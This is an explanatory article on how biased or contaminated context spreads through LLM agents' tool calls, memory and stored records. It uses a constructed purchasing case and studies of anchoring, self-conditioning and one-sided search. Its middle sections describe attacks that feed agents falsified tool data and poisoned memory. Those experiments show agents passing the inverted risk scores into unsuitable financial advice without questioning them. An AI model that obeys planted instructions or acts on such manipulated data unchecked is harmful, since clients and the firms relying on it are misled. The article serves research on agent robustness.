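# How biased context spreads through an AI agent's actions, and why step-by-step checks can miss it

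## Agents, context and what makes a context biased

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, other software carries them out, and the results feed into the model's next choice. Each choice depends on the agent's context, which is all the text the model can read at that moment, such as instructions, the conversation so far, files, tool output and notes from earlier work. A context is biased when its content, or the selection of that content, pushes the agent's judgements in one direction, away from what the full evidence supports.

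A chatbot with a biased context gives a slanted answer, which the user can accept or reject. An agent can also carry the slant into a program it edits, a database it writes to or an email it sends, where a later agent or a person may take it for an established fact.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program called the harness combines the user's request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and facts such as the current folder, then sends all of this text to the model as a prompt. The model responds with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness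 runs any requested command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final message, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. This saves computation, but a remark in the prompt at the first step will still be there at the fiftieth unless the harness has shortened the text in between. Codex assigns each item a role, and system instructions rank above user instructions. An item's role determines how much weight it should carry but doesn't indicate whether it is true.

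*AgentSentry* (2026), a paper on defending agents against planted instructions, describes the loop in symbols. Let c stand for the agent's context and o for the state of the outside world that its tools can reach, such as an inbox, a calendar or a file system. The model maps context to an action, a = T(c). The harness then adds whatever the tool returned to c, and the action moves the outside world from o to a new state. Because o does not appear in T(c), a fact in the company database can affect the model's choice only if an earlier step brought it into the context.

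### What remains when a session ends

A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can process at once. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, begins each session with a fresh context window. Instruction files that people write and notes that the agent writes for itself carry over, and the agent loads both at the start of every conversation. The model treats them "as context, not enforced configuration", so they can influence its choices but don't guarantee that it will follow them.

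Long sessions lose material too. When a conversation nears the limit of the window, many harnesses compact it by having the model write a summary, which then replaces the original. Anthropic says that Claude Code's summaries keep design decisions and unresolved bugs and drop redundant tool output. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that such choices are irreversible unless the system stores the original elsewhere, and that it is hard to know which parts later steps will need. The hosted service it describes therefore keeps a log of every event outside the window, so that the agent can reread it.

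Persistent state is everything that outlasts a step or a session and can be read again, such as code, database records, memory files and sent messages. It is often what the agent is meant to produce. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is in many cases the code it leaves on the user's machine. A memory file on a disk is persistent state, and its text becomes context when the harness loads it.

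### A constructed example

The following case is constructed. No real firm lies behind it, and the figures are there to make the steps easy to follow.

A manufacturer uses an agent to help with purchasing. At the start of a session, the agent reads several files, including a note that supplier A is unreliable. The note gives no figures or source, and nothing in the firm's records supports it. A manager asks the agent to review the rules for reordering parts. With the note in its context, the agent queries the delivery database for supplier A and finds 40 late deliveries in 2,000 orders, a rate of 2%. It never looks up supplier B, which has the same rate, with 90 late deliveries in 4,500 orders.

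The agent takes the 40 late deliveries as confirmation of the note. It changes the reorder script so that orders go to B first, writes "high risk" beside A's name in the supplier table, and emails the buyers to warn them about A. Some weeks later, a second agent in a new session has to choose a supplier for a new part. It sees "high risk" in the supplier table, in a column where the firm keeps its assessments, and treats the flag as a finding.

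Every number in this story is correct. If the agent had looked up only B, it would have found more than twice as many late deliveries and could have condemned B by the same reasoning. The mistake was not comparing the rates, which is hard to see in any single action.

Contamination is the presence of false, slanted or corrupted material in context or persistent state, whether by accident or by design. Here it begins with the note. Propagation is the passage of a flaw from context into an action's result, and from there into later context. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "propagation" in a related sense, for the movement of signs of uncertainty, such as a confidence score, from one part of a system to another, with changes in their scope, form, reader or use on the way. The paper warns of cascading failure, in which a system stores results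 that rest on weak evidence and later uses them to justify further decisions. The supplier flag follows that pattern because an unsupported remark has become a rating.

A channel is a route by which a flaw spreads. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two in a test agent that gives financial advice. The agent starts each turn afresh, except for a small memory of the client's risk tolerance, goals, constraints and recent decisions. Corrupted market data can shape a recommendation directly in the same turn, through the information channel, or alter the memory and so shape recommendations in later turns, through the memory channel. Agents in real use leave more kinds of trace than this, so it helps to separate the channels by the form the flaw takes.

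| Channel | In the constructed example | What a later step can read |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | The query on supplier A | 40 late deliveries, with no figure for B |
| Code | The changed reorder script | A rule that puts B first |
| Stored record | The entry in the supplier table | "High risk", in the column for assessments |
| Message | The email to the buyers | A warning from the purchasing system |
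| Summary | A compacted version of the session, if the harness makes one | The conclusion about A, perhaps without the query behind it |

### Bias and random error

In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain the difference between bias and noise with teams at a shooting arcade. The five members of each team share one rifle and fire one shot each. If the shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, the team is biased, and a sixth shot would probably land in the same area. A team whose shots scatter widely around the bull's-eye is noisy.

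The distinction matters because repetition cures only noise. Suppose that n judgements estimate the same true value. Each one misses by a constant b, the bias, plus a random error that averages zero and has variance σ². If the random errors are independent, the average of the n judgements misses by b plus the average of the random errors, and that second part has variance σ²/n. The mean squared error of the average is therefore

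b² + σ²/n.

Supplier A's true late rate is 2%. Suppose that runs of an agent with the note in context estimate it at 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Then b is 3 and σ is 2, so a single run has a mean squared error of 9 + 4 = 13. Averaging four runs lowers the error to 10, and averaging a hundred lowers it to 9.04. Averaging more runs can't lower it below 9, because every run has the same note in context.

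The formula assumes that the random errors are independent. *DICE* (2021), a paper on combining neural networks, takes a more general version from Ueda and Nakano (1996). It adds a term for covariance, the degree to which the judgements err together: bias² + variance/n + (1 − 1/n) × covariance. The covariance term gives another way to describe a shared context. For one particular note, the pull is a fixed b. Across many notes, some against a supplier and some in its favour, the pulls may cancel out, leaving the agent with no overall bias. But runs that share a note still err together, so as more runs are averaged, the error of their average shrinks towards the covariance rather than zero.

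All this holds for numerical estimates and squared error. According to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025), earlier work had an exact decomposition of this kind only for squared error. Many of an agent's choices are between labels, and taking a majority vote over repeated runs can make a wrong choice more likely. If the note leads each run to write "high risk" wrongly with probability 0.8, and the runs are otherwise independent, a majority vote over five runs is wrong about 94% of the time.

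### Neighbouring problems

A model can also have a prejudice in its weights, the numbers set by training. That prejudice is present in every run of the model, whereas a biased context affects only the runs that include it. Comparing runs with different contexts can separate the two. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model the same task with no memories of the user, with neutral memories, and with memories that expressed a leaning such as impatience or thrift. It attributed to the leaning only the shift beyond what neutral memories produced. The weights were the same in every condition, so they cannot by themselves explain the difference. But they affect how strongly a model responds to a given remark, so prejudice in the weights and bias in the context can compound each other.

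A stale fact, such as an old telephone number for supplier A, is contamination in the sense above because it is false. It makes one call fail but does not bias the agent's view of the supplier. An outdated report that A has lost its safety certificate, however, could bias every later judgement about A. Staleness refers only to a statement's age, so a stale statement causes bias only if it also skews the agent's judgement.

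In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will follow them. These attacks can spread through the same channels as an unintentional bias. Attackers can also mislead an agent without hidden instructions. In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues left the model's own instructions unchanged but altered the data its tools returned, so that speculative shares appeared safe and safe shares appeared risky. No attacker planted the note about supplier A, and it contains no command, so a filter that searches for hidden commands would not detect it.

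*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts AI bias into three categories. Statistical bias is systematic distortion, unlike random error, which "balances out on the average". It can arise from an unrepresentative sample even if no one is prejudiced. Human, or cognitive, bias is systematic error in people's thinking, such as the habit of looking for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Systemic bias, the social sense of the word, occurs when an institution's procedures favour some groups over others, and it doesn't require conscious prejudice either.

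Bias here is mainly statistical, though bias in the other senses can cause it. An employee may have written the note after remembering one bad delivery and forgetting fifty good ones, or because the firm has always distrusted suppliers from a certain region. In either case the agent receives a context that leans one way. The agent's one-sided query resembles a person's search for confirmation, but the definition of biased context doesn't assume that the model thinks as people do.

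### Hard cases

A context is biased only relative to a particular judgement. Suppose a manager tells the agent to look only at supplier A. If the question is how many of A's orders arrived late, A's records are all the evidence the agent needs. But the same records are a biased context for deciding whether A is a worse risk than its rivals, because they leave the rivals out. An instruction to buy only from A sets a goal and contains no claim about the world that evidence could contradict, so an agent that follows it has not misjudged anything.

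A house coding style is meant to push everything an agent writes in one direction. No body of evidence shows that a four-space indent is correct; the firm simply chose it. Dabas and colleagues restrict their study to memories with "no legitimate relevance to the request", which is also a good test of how far such a preference should reach. In one of their scenarios, the user likes to skim novels, which is no reason for an agent to choose quick over comprehensive validation before a large merge of a production catalogue. By the same test, a brevity rule in a style guide may justify shortening comments, but not removing the error checks from a payment script. Relevance is a matter of judgement, and the researchers had people confirm that each set of biased memories was irrelevant to its task.

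A report can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. "Supplier A delivered late 40 times" is accurate, but it is biased context for choosing between A and B if B's record is missing. Calling every selective context biased would be too strict, because context windows are finite. Anthropic advises developers to look for the smallest set of highly informative text that will do the job. Omission becomes bias when the missing material would affect the judgement and leaving it out favours one answer. A one-sided context is also not always biased. If B had delivered late in only 0.2% of its orders, the note about A would have pushed the agent towards the truth, even though its author had no grounds for it.

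This definition can be hard to apply in practice because it refers to the full evidence, which nobody may have. Experimenters get around this with a paired run: they run the same task twice, once with clean input and once with contaminated input, so that they can trace differences in behaviour to the input. Wu and colleagues did this with ten users' financial-advice conversations, each 23 steps long. The clean run shows what the agent would have done without the contamination, though that is not necessarily right.

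## Why a model's next step follows what is already in its context

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text in its context:

P(next token | instructions, files, tool results, the model's own earlier output).

The model receives everything to the right of the bar in the same form, as a string of tokens. In the purchasing example, this includes both the note that supplier A is unreliable and the count of 40 late deliveries. Training can teach a model to give a database result more weight than a rumour, and role labels or words such as "unconfirmed" help it do so. But when a guess the model wrote ten steps ago comes back as input, no field shows whether anyone has checked it.

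Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, demonstrated this with a simple task. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, processed a ledger one record at a time and wrote a running count with each answer. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed the count in one of the model's past answers to be ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still ten too high about 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count preceded each new message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. The model ran with "thinking" turned off, so it did not write out its reasoning before answering.

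Sinha, Arun and colleagues hypothesise in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that this behaviour comes from training, much of which consists of predicting the most likely continuation of a text. They link it to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. A model that continues a pattern of correct examples may also continue a pattern of mistakes. Their experiments test only the behaviour, not this explanation for it.

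An agent also writes its own next query, so bias in its context affects both which evidence it retrieves and how it interprets that evidence. Context can bias a model in four distinct ways. Anchoring pulls the model towards a value, verdict or candidate answer it has already seen. Framing changes the model's judgement through the wording of the task. Error repetition occurs when mistakes in the model's history make similar mistakes more likely. One-sided search occurs when the model looks mostly for evidence that would fit what it already supposes.

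### Anchoring and framing

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw, changing only the words around the code. To test anchoring, they told the models that an automated analysis had marked the code "safe" or "vulnerable". In a softer version, they mentioned only that the code had or had not passed the usual security checks. To test framing, they told the models either that recognising safe code prevents delays from false alarms or that a missed flaw could lead to a breach.

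The table shows results for five of the models on 435 flawed C and C++ snippets. Each figure is the share of flaws the model flagged under the alarming wording minus the share it flagged under the reassuring wording, in percentage points.

| Model | Explicit label | Passed or failed checks | Delay or breach framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | +40.9 | +20.4 | +35.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +10.1 | +13.6 |
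| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 | +7.8 | +19.9 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9.4 | +21.6 | +29.7 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9.3 | −0.5 (not significant) | +21.5 |

GPT 5.2 shifted in the opposite direction from the explicit label. When the prompt called the code vulnerable, the model found about nine points fewer flaws than with a neutral prompt. Mistral also shifted away from the explicit label, but it followed the softer one. The direction of a context's bias therefore doesn't determine which way a given model will shift.

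Framing had a more uniform effect, with all eight models flagging more code after the warning about breaches than after the remark about delays. The remark about delays lowered detection by 25 points on average compared with the neutral prompt, while the warning changed it by less than one point. Across all languages and prompt versions, the average shift relative to neutral detection was 33.2% for framing and 23.5% for anchoring.

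Context can influence individual verdicts even when its average effect is near zero. When the researchers attributed the code to either a senior or a junior engineer, Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate barely changed, because 12 verdicts flipped in one direction and 15 in the other. The models gave only single answers with explanations of at most ten words, which left them little room to reason.

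Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied anchoring in agents that choose what to read. They tested ten models on questions about invented people and events, with a small collection of documents for each question. The first page of search results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. When the misleading document came first, agents adopted the wrong answer more often, by 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect was detectable in nine of the ten models. When the models instead received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten.

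The two models failed at different steps. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 runs where it opened the document supporting the right one, but it did in 43% of the runs where it didn't open that document. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the document and still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of those runs. Agents had only three tool calls per question, so the experiment probably overstates the effect for agents that can search longer. The comparison with full evidence also doesn't isolate the effect of searching, because it removed the need to open documents too.

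### Repetition of earlier errors

If every step had the same probability p of being right, independently of the others, a run of t steps would be error-free with probability pᵗ. At p = 0.99, this falls to one half after 69 steps. Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers. On every turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

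A history with no errors showed the effect of length alone. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell further, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy to length alone, but still lost accuracy when the history contained errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that in long chains of reasoning, too, an error at one step made an error at the next more likely.

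Such errors cluster. Suppose a model makes an error 1% of the time after a correct step and 20% of the time after a wrong one. Its overall error rate is about 1.2%, but two errors in a row are about 16 times as common as they would be if errors occurred independently at that rate.

Thinking removed self-conditioning in this task. Qwen3 models in thinking mode kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. However, the measure counts a turn as correct if the model updates the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so a stable score does not necessarily mean that the model repaired an inherited error.

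On harder problems, thinking gave much less protection. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, on eight tasks: four mathematics competitions, two sets of general and scientific questions, a code-reasoning test and an arithmetic puzzle. They chose problems that strong open-weight models solved only some of the time, and used those models' incorrect solutions as drafts. Each tested model attempted a problem either from scratch or with one or two of these drafts in its context. When they included drafts, the researchers told the model to check each one step by step before writing its own solution.

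Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points for most open-weight models. One wrong draft reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 19% on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American competition. Qwen3-32B fell from 58% to 34% on graduate-level science questions. GPT-5 and the Gemini models, which the researchers tested only on mathematics, lost much less and sometimes nothing. For instance, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on the AIME set, which contained only 13 problems.

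Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to see what the models took from the drafts. In this game, a player combines four whole numbers into an expression equal to 24, using each number once. Each expression forms a tree with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points. Tree edit distance is the fewest nodes one can insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into another.

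If the task is to make 24 from the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6, the draft (6 × 4) + (3 − 2) is wrong because it equals 25. Changing the plus sign to a multiplication sign gives (6 × 4) × (3 − 2), which equals 24, so this correct answer is one change away from the draft. The expression (6 × 2) + (3 × 4) also equals 24 but is three changes away. A small distance from a wrong draft therefore shows only that an answer has a similar structure, not that it is wrong. Across the models, solutions written with a wrong draft in context were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch, so the models had reused part of its structure even when they tried to produce something new.

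When the researchers told the model that the draft was wrong and warned it against copying, accuracy still fell well below that of a fresh attempt on every benchmark they report except the general-knowledge one. In runs where the model itself had correctly rejected the draft, the Nemotron models recovered much of the lost accuracy and sometimes beat their own fresh attempts, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its own. In the Game of 24, the new expressions generally still resembled the rejected draft.

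Serval's reminder worked better, perhaps because it supplied the correct number. A model that is only told a draft is wrong has to find the correct answer itself, with the draft still in its context. Similarly, a line giving both suppliers' late rates might help the purchasing agent more than a comment that the note on supplier A is doubtful.

Repeated revision can make a model's answers worse. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refined its own previous answer, its accuracy declined from round to round, while majority voting over fresh attempts raised it.

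Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning the context. In the first, the model revised the draft before using it. In the second, it wrote a general strategy from scratch and then kept only the draft steps that were correct and useful. The table shows percent accuracy on the science questions. The "wrong draft" column comes from runs without the instruction to check the draft, because the runs with cleaned drafts also omitted it.

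| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2 | 38.2 | 46.9 | 54.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 58.4 |

Filtering recovered most or all of the loss here. It recovered less on the code task, where Qwen3-32B reached 63% with a filtered draft and 76% with no draft. Both methods at least doubled the amount of computation.

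The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples to reuse correct drafts and to start over after finding an error. This training raised its score on the 2024 AIME problems with a wrong draft in context from 17.5% to 40.6%, which is still below the 51.9% it scored without a draft or the extra training. On the 2025 problems, it gained only two points.

In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues improved results by showing the model only its most recent turns. This works when those turns contain all the history the next step needs, as the latest total can, but that is seldom true of a purchasing review or a software project. Prompting models to recheck their earlier answers had mixed results, partly because the rechecking filled the context window.

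Past work still influences newer agents. Xiao and Yu gave nine models a history of ten unproductive search steps and compared the results with those from a neutral history of the same shape and length. After the unproductive history, Claude Opus 5 switched to a productive strategy 15 points less often, and GPT-5.6 Sol 5 points less often. MiniMax M2.5 showed no difference. Describing the failed work as someone else's rather than the agent's own made no detectable difference, so an agent that picks up another's notes may be just as reluctant to change course.

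How often this happens in ordinary use is less certain. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, attributes between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi-K2.6) of failures to problems with keeping track of a long task. In the largest group of these failures, the turn was correct in itself but started from a wrong intermediate result. These cases show that errors carry forward, but they don't show self-conditioning, in which an earlier error makes the model worse at a later step.

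### One-sided search for evidence

In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other sequences and learn whether each one fitted. Many people guessed a rule such as "even numbers that go up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12. That sequence fits both their guess and the real rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the real rule but not the guess.

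In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of this task to eleven language models, five without thinking and six with it. For each model, they divided the number of tests that contradicted its current guess by the number that agreed with it. The ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model mostly tried sequences that its own guess allowed. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

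Thinking mode again helped but did not remove the habit. It raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, while the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The researchers then tried two prompts developed for people. One asked the model for a test that was the opposite of the previous one in some respect, and the other asked it to track two complementary rules. In thinking mode, these prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Without thinking, the second prompt cut Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 10%, so a prompt that helps one model can hurt another.

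Testing a case that fits one's guess can be useful, because if the real rule is narrower than the guess, the test can fail and reveal the error. In the purchasing example, the agent had good reason to look up supplier A, since a record with no late deliveries would have counted strongly against the note. Its mistake was not looking up supplier B as well.

Xiao and Yu traced the same tendency through a document search by putting a wrong hypothesis in the user's request. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, and the share of its runs in which the search returned any contrary evidence fell by 41 points. GLM-5's accuracy fell by 21 points even though its searches returned contrary evidence just as often, so the problem arose later, in which documents it opened or how it used what it read. Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 lost no accuracy. Some instructions meant to help made agents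 open more contrary documents but answer less accurately.

### Proper use of context and undue influence

An agent that ignored its context could not follow an instruction, act on a query result or learn a company's file format from examples. Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts generally improved performance, and that the model they had trained to start afresh after an error became worse at using correct drafts. Measuring an influence of context on an answer is therefore not enough to show a fault. That also requires judging how much influence the text deserves.

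Bayes' rule gives a standard for factual claims:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

Suppose the purchasing agent begins with even odds that supplier A is worse than B, and a note of this kind is twice as likely to exist if A is worse. The note then justifies raising the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. An average supplier would have about forty late deliveries, so in this example that count leaves the odds unchanged. The "high risk" entry in the supplier table came from the note, so it doesn't change them either. If a later agent treats the note, the count and the entry as three separate pieces of evidence, each worth a factor of two, it arrives at 8 to 1, or 89%, even though only the note justified a change.

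Few agents have numbers like these, but simpler tests follow from the rule. Swapping the order of two documents adds no evidence about which one is right, so if the answer changes, the order has undue influence. Similarly, once a model has correctly found a draft to be wrong, the draft should no longer lower the model's accuracy.

The security experiment is a harder case because some of the added text could reasonably matter. A warning from a reliable scanner is evidence of a flaw, and the wording of a task can show what the user cares about. If a missed flaw does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, a reviewer should flag code when the probability of a flaw exceeds F/(F + M). A prompt that stresses delays suggests a higher F, so a careful reviewer might flag less code.

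Shahriar and colleagues argue that the models were nonetheless biased. Across 48 combinations of model and prompt, each additional point of detection came with about one additional point of false alarms. If the models had only inspected the code more closely, false alarms should not have risen. This argument is incomplete because the experimenters attached the labels regardless of whether they were true, so a reviewer who trusted the scanner and could not settle the matter from the code would also flag more harmless snippets. The models' explanations are stronger evidence of bias. Of the nine flawed snippets that GPT 5.2 flagged only when the prompt named an expert author, it identified the real flaw in two and reported a clearly wrong one in five.

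## How tool calls carry a bias

A tool call can carry a bias into an agent's context or out of it. A tool can return slanted data, which enters the context and shapes what the agent does next. A context that is already slanted can also lead the agent to run the wrong query, fill in the wrong argument or act on the wrong record. Both happened in the purchasing example. The note about supplier A narrowed the agent's query to A, and the one-sided result then seemed to confirm the note.

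### Slanted results

Wu and colleagues tested the first direction in their paired runs by replaying real clients' messages to financial-advice agents built on seven models. At each of the 23 steps, the agent called a market-data tool and could also call a news tool. It then recommended a ranked list of three to five shares from a set of ten. Each share had a risk score from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative).

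In the contaminated runs, the researchers replaced every risk score r with 6 − r, so a 5 became a 1. They cut the volatility shown for risky shares to 30% of the real figure, doubled it for safe shares and adjusted the expected returns to match. They also added a high-risk fund with a displayed score of 1 and put three false headlines at the top of the news.

One client wanted steady income and little risk. In both runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided at the first step to keep only shares with a score of 2 or less. With clean data, this rule selected Verizon, Procter & Gamble, Linde and ExxonMobil, whose scores average 1.5. With contaminated data, it selected Simon Property, 3M and Amazon, whose real scores are all 4. The rule suited the client in both runs, so a reviewer who saw only the agent's reasoning would have had no grounds to object.

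The usual measure for such lists is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It gives each share a relevance grade, here based on expert rankings, and counts grades near the top of the list more heavily. It then divides the total by the best possible total, so a perfect list scores 1. The researchers also used a safety-penalised version, in which any share too risky for the client gets a grade of zero. If a cautious client's list swaps a share with a risk score of 1 for an equally relevant share with a risk score of 4, the penalised score falls but ordinary NDCG stays the same.

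In the table, the two "quality kept" columns compare the contaminated run's score with the clean run's, so 1 means no loss. A turn counts as unsuitable if any recommended share exceeds the limit for the client's stated risk tolerance. The limit is 2 for low tolerance and 3 for moderate.

| Model | Quality kept (NDCG) | Unsuitable turns | Quality kept (safety-penalised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 93% | 0.57 |
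| Mistral Large 3 | 1.10 | 90% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.05 | 88% | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.25 | 87% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.12 | 80% | 0.70 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.99 | 68% | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.03 | 65% | 0.71 |

Ordinary NDCG stayed about the same or rose, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have seen no problem. In the contaminated runs, 65–93% of turns were unsuitable, but this overstates the effect of the contamination because 46–78% were already unsuitable in the clean runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, contamination raised the rate from 78% to 93%. The clean rates were high because a single risky share made a turn unsuitable, the agents had only ten shares to choose from, and some clients picked riskier shares than their stated tolerance allowed.

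Ranking quality might have held up only because the experts also ranked the risky shares in this set highly. To test this, the researchers reassigned the risk scores so that the lowest-ranked shares were the riskiest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still kept 95% of its ranking quality. However, in this test contamination added only three percentage points to its rate of unsuitable turns, which was already 89% in the clean run.

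### Whether the agents noticed

Wu and colleagues searched all 1,563 contaminated turns for phrases such as "suspicious" or "data seems off" and found no case where an agent openly questioned the reliability of its tools. In about 5 of its 230 turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did remark that the risk scale seemed inverted, but it then relied on the falsified volatility figures. When agents quoted a risk score for a stock whose score had been altered, they gave the false one 80% of the time. This proportion ranged from 11% for Ministral 3 14B to 100% for both Qwen models.

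This trust is partly intended. Developers tell such agents to base their answers on tool data because a model that relies on its training is more likely to state outdated or invented facts. GPT-5.2 showed some resistance at the first step with the cautious client, when it received the inverted scores but still recommended Linde, Procter & Gamble and ExxonMobil.

*Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the paper that adds an eighth model, reports on a check that compared the tool data with the model's own knowledge. On a frontier model, the check flagged contamination in 99–100% of turns, but the advice was no more suitable overall. Asking the agent to verify its own advice also failed, because the agent checked the advice against the same manipulated data.

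### The two channels and weaker contamination

Wu and colleagues first looked at turns where the clean and contaminated runs held identical memories, to separate the information channel (tool data) from the memory channel (the stored client profile). The results are clearest for Qwen3-32B, because two clean runs of it produced the same recommendations. Its memories matched between the clean and contaminated runs in 59% of turns, and its recommendations still differed in 79% of those turns.

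The researchers describe this split as diagnostic rather than causal. Turns where the memories happen to match are not a random sample and may differ from the other turns in ways that also affect the advice.

A second experiment, run only on Claude Sonnet 4.6, came closer to a causal test by controlling the memory directly. In one condition, the tools returned contaminated data, but the researchers reset the memory at every turn to its state in the clean run. In the other, the tools returned clean data and the memory came from the contaminated run.

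The next table compares these conditions with several weaker forms of contamination. Drift measures how much the recommended list differs from the clean run's list, weighting the order of the shares at 0.7 and the choice of shares at 0.3. Zero means the lists are identical. Claude's output varies even when its input doesn't, so the first row gives the drift between two clean runs.

| Contamination (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Drift | Unsuitable turns |
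|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | 78.3% |
| Headlines only | 0.176 | 78.7% |
| Memory only | 0.186 | 83.0% |
| Small changes to the figures | 0.233 | 93.9% |
| All tool data, with clean memory | 0.314 | 94.8% |
| All tool data and memory | 0.384 | 92.6% |

Contaminated tool data alone produced as many unsuitable turns as the full treatment. Contaminated memory alone raised the rate of unsuitable turns by about five percentage points, and the drift was barely larger than between two clean runs.

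Memory could still matter in individual conversations. One client began with a low risk tolerance, and the contaminated agent recommended Simon Property and Amazon. The system automatically stored these recommendations as "recent decisions". At the third turn, the agent took its own earlier advice as a sign that the client accepted more risk, and raised the recorded tolerance to moderate. By the twelfth turn, the recorded tolerance was high in the contaminated run and moderate in the clean run.

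The headlines-only result is weaker than Wu and colleagues suggest. They report a statistically significant drift, but they appear to have tested only whether it is above zero. Two clean runs differed from each other by almost as much, and the rate of unsuitable turns rose by less than half a point. Vaguer headlines that named no shares gave similar results. The agents could also skip the news tool, so they may not always have read the headlines.

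Small changes to the figures had a clearer effect. The researchers moved each risk score by at most one point, made smaller changes to the other figures and left the news unchanged. The rate of unsuitable turns was as high as under full contamination, although the mismatches were less severe. On a measure of how far the shares exceed the client's limit, the clean run scored 1.38, the run with small changes 1.55 and the fully contaminated run 1.65.

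The main contamination was extreme and deliberate. It inverted the whole risk scale and changed the other figures to match, which an ordinary data error is unlikely to do. A simple comparison with the correct scores caught it in every contaminated turn but would miss changes of one point. The clients' messages were also recordings, so no client could object to the advice.

The note about supplier A is closer to the headlines than to the inverted scores, because it makes a claim without figures. This experiment therefore provides little evidence that such a note, returned by a tool alongside accurate data, would change an agent's choices. The evidence is stronger for small errors in the numbers an agent uses to filter its options.

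### Slanted calls

*DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting when an agent's memory distorts its behaviour, distinguishes three ways the agent's next action can change. The agent can choose a different tool, give the tool different arguments, or arrange its calls differently. The paper also separates a changed action from a changed outcome, since a different plan may do no harm.

The purchasing agent chose the right tool and gave it a valid argument, "supplier A". But its calls as a whole were biased because they left out supplier B.

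Dabas and colleagues measured changes in arguments across eight models and 105 professional tasks. For each task, they identified the settings that affected safety, performance or compliance. They counted how many of these moved to a worse value than the model had chosen with no memories. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of the settings got worse with neutral memories, compared with 38% to 83% with biased memories.

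These are worst-case figures because a language model revised each scenario over four attempts to produce the largest possible shift in GPT-5.2, and the researchers kept the version that worked best. Shared vocabulary also contributed to the effect. For example, a memory about flying economy can make a model more likely to choose a setting called "economy" in an unrelated tool. To test this, the researchers swapped memories between scenarios so that the memories no longer shared words with the request or the settings. The shift was then 85% of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

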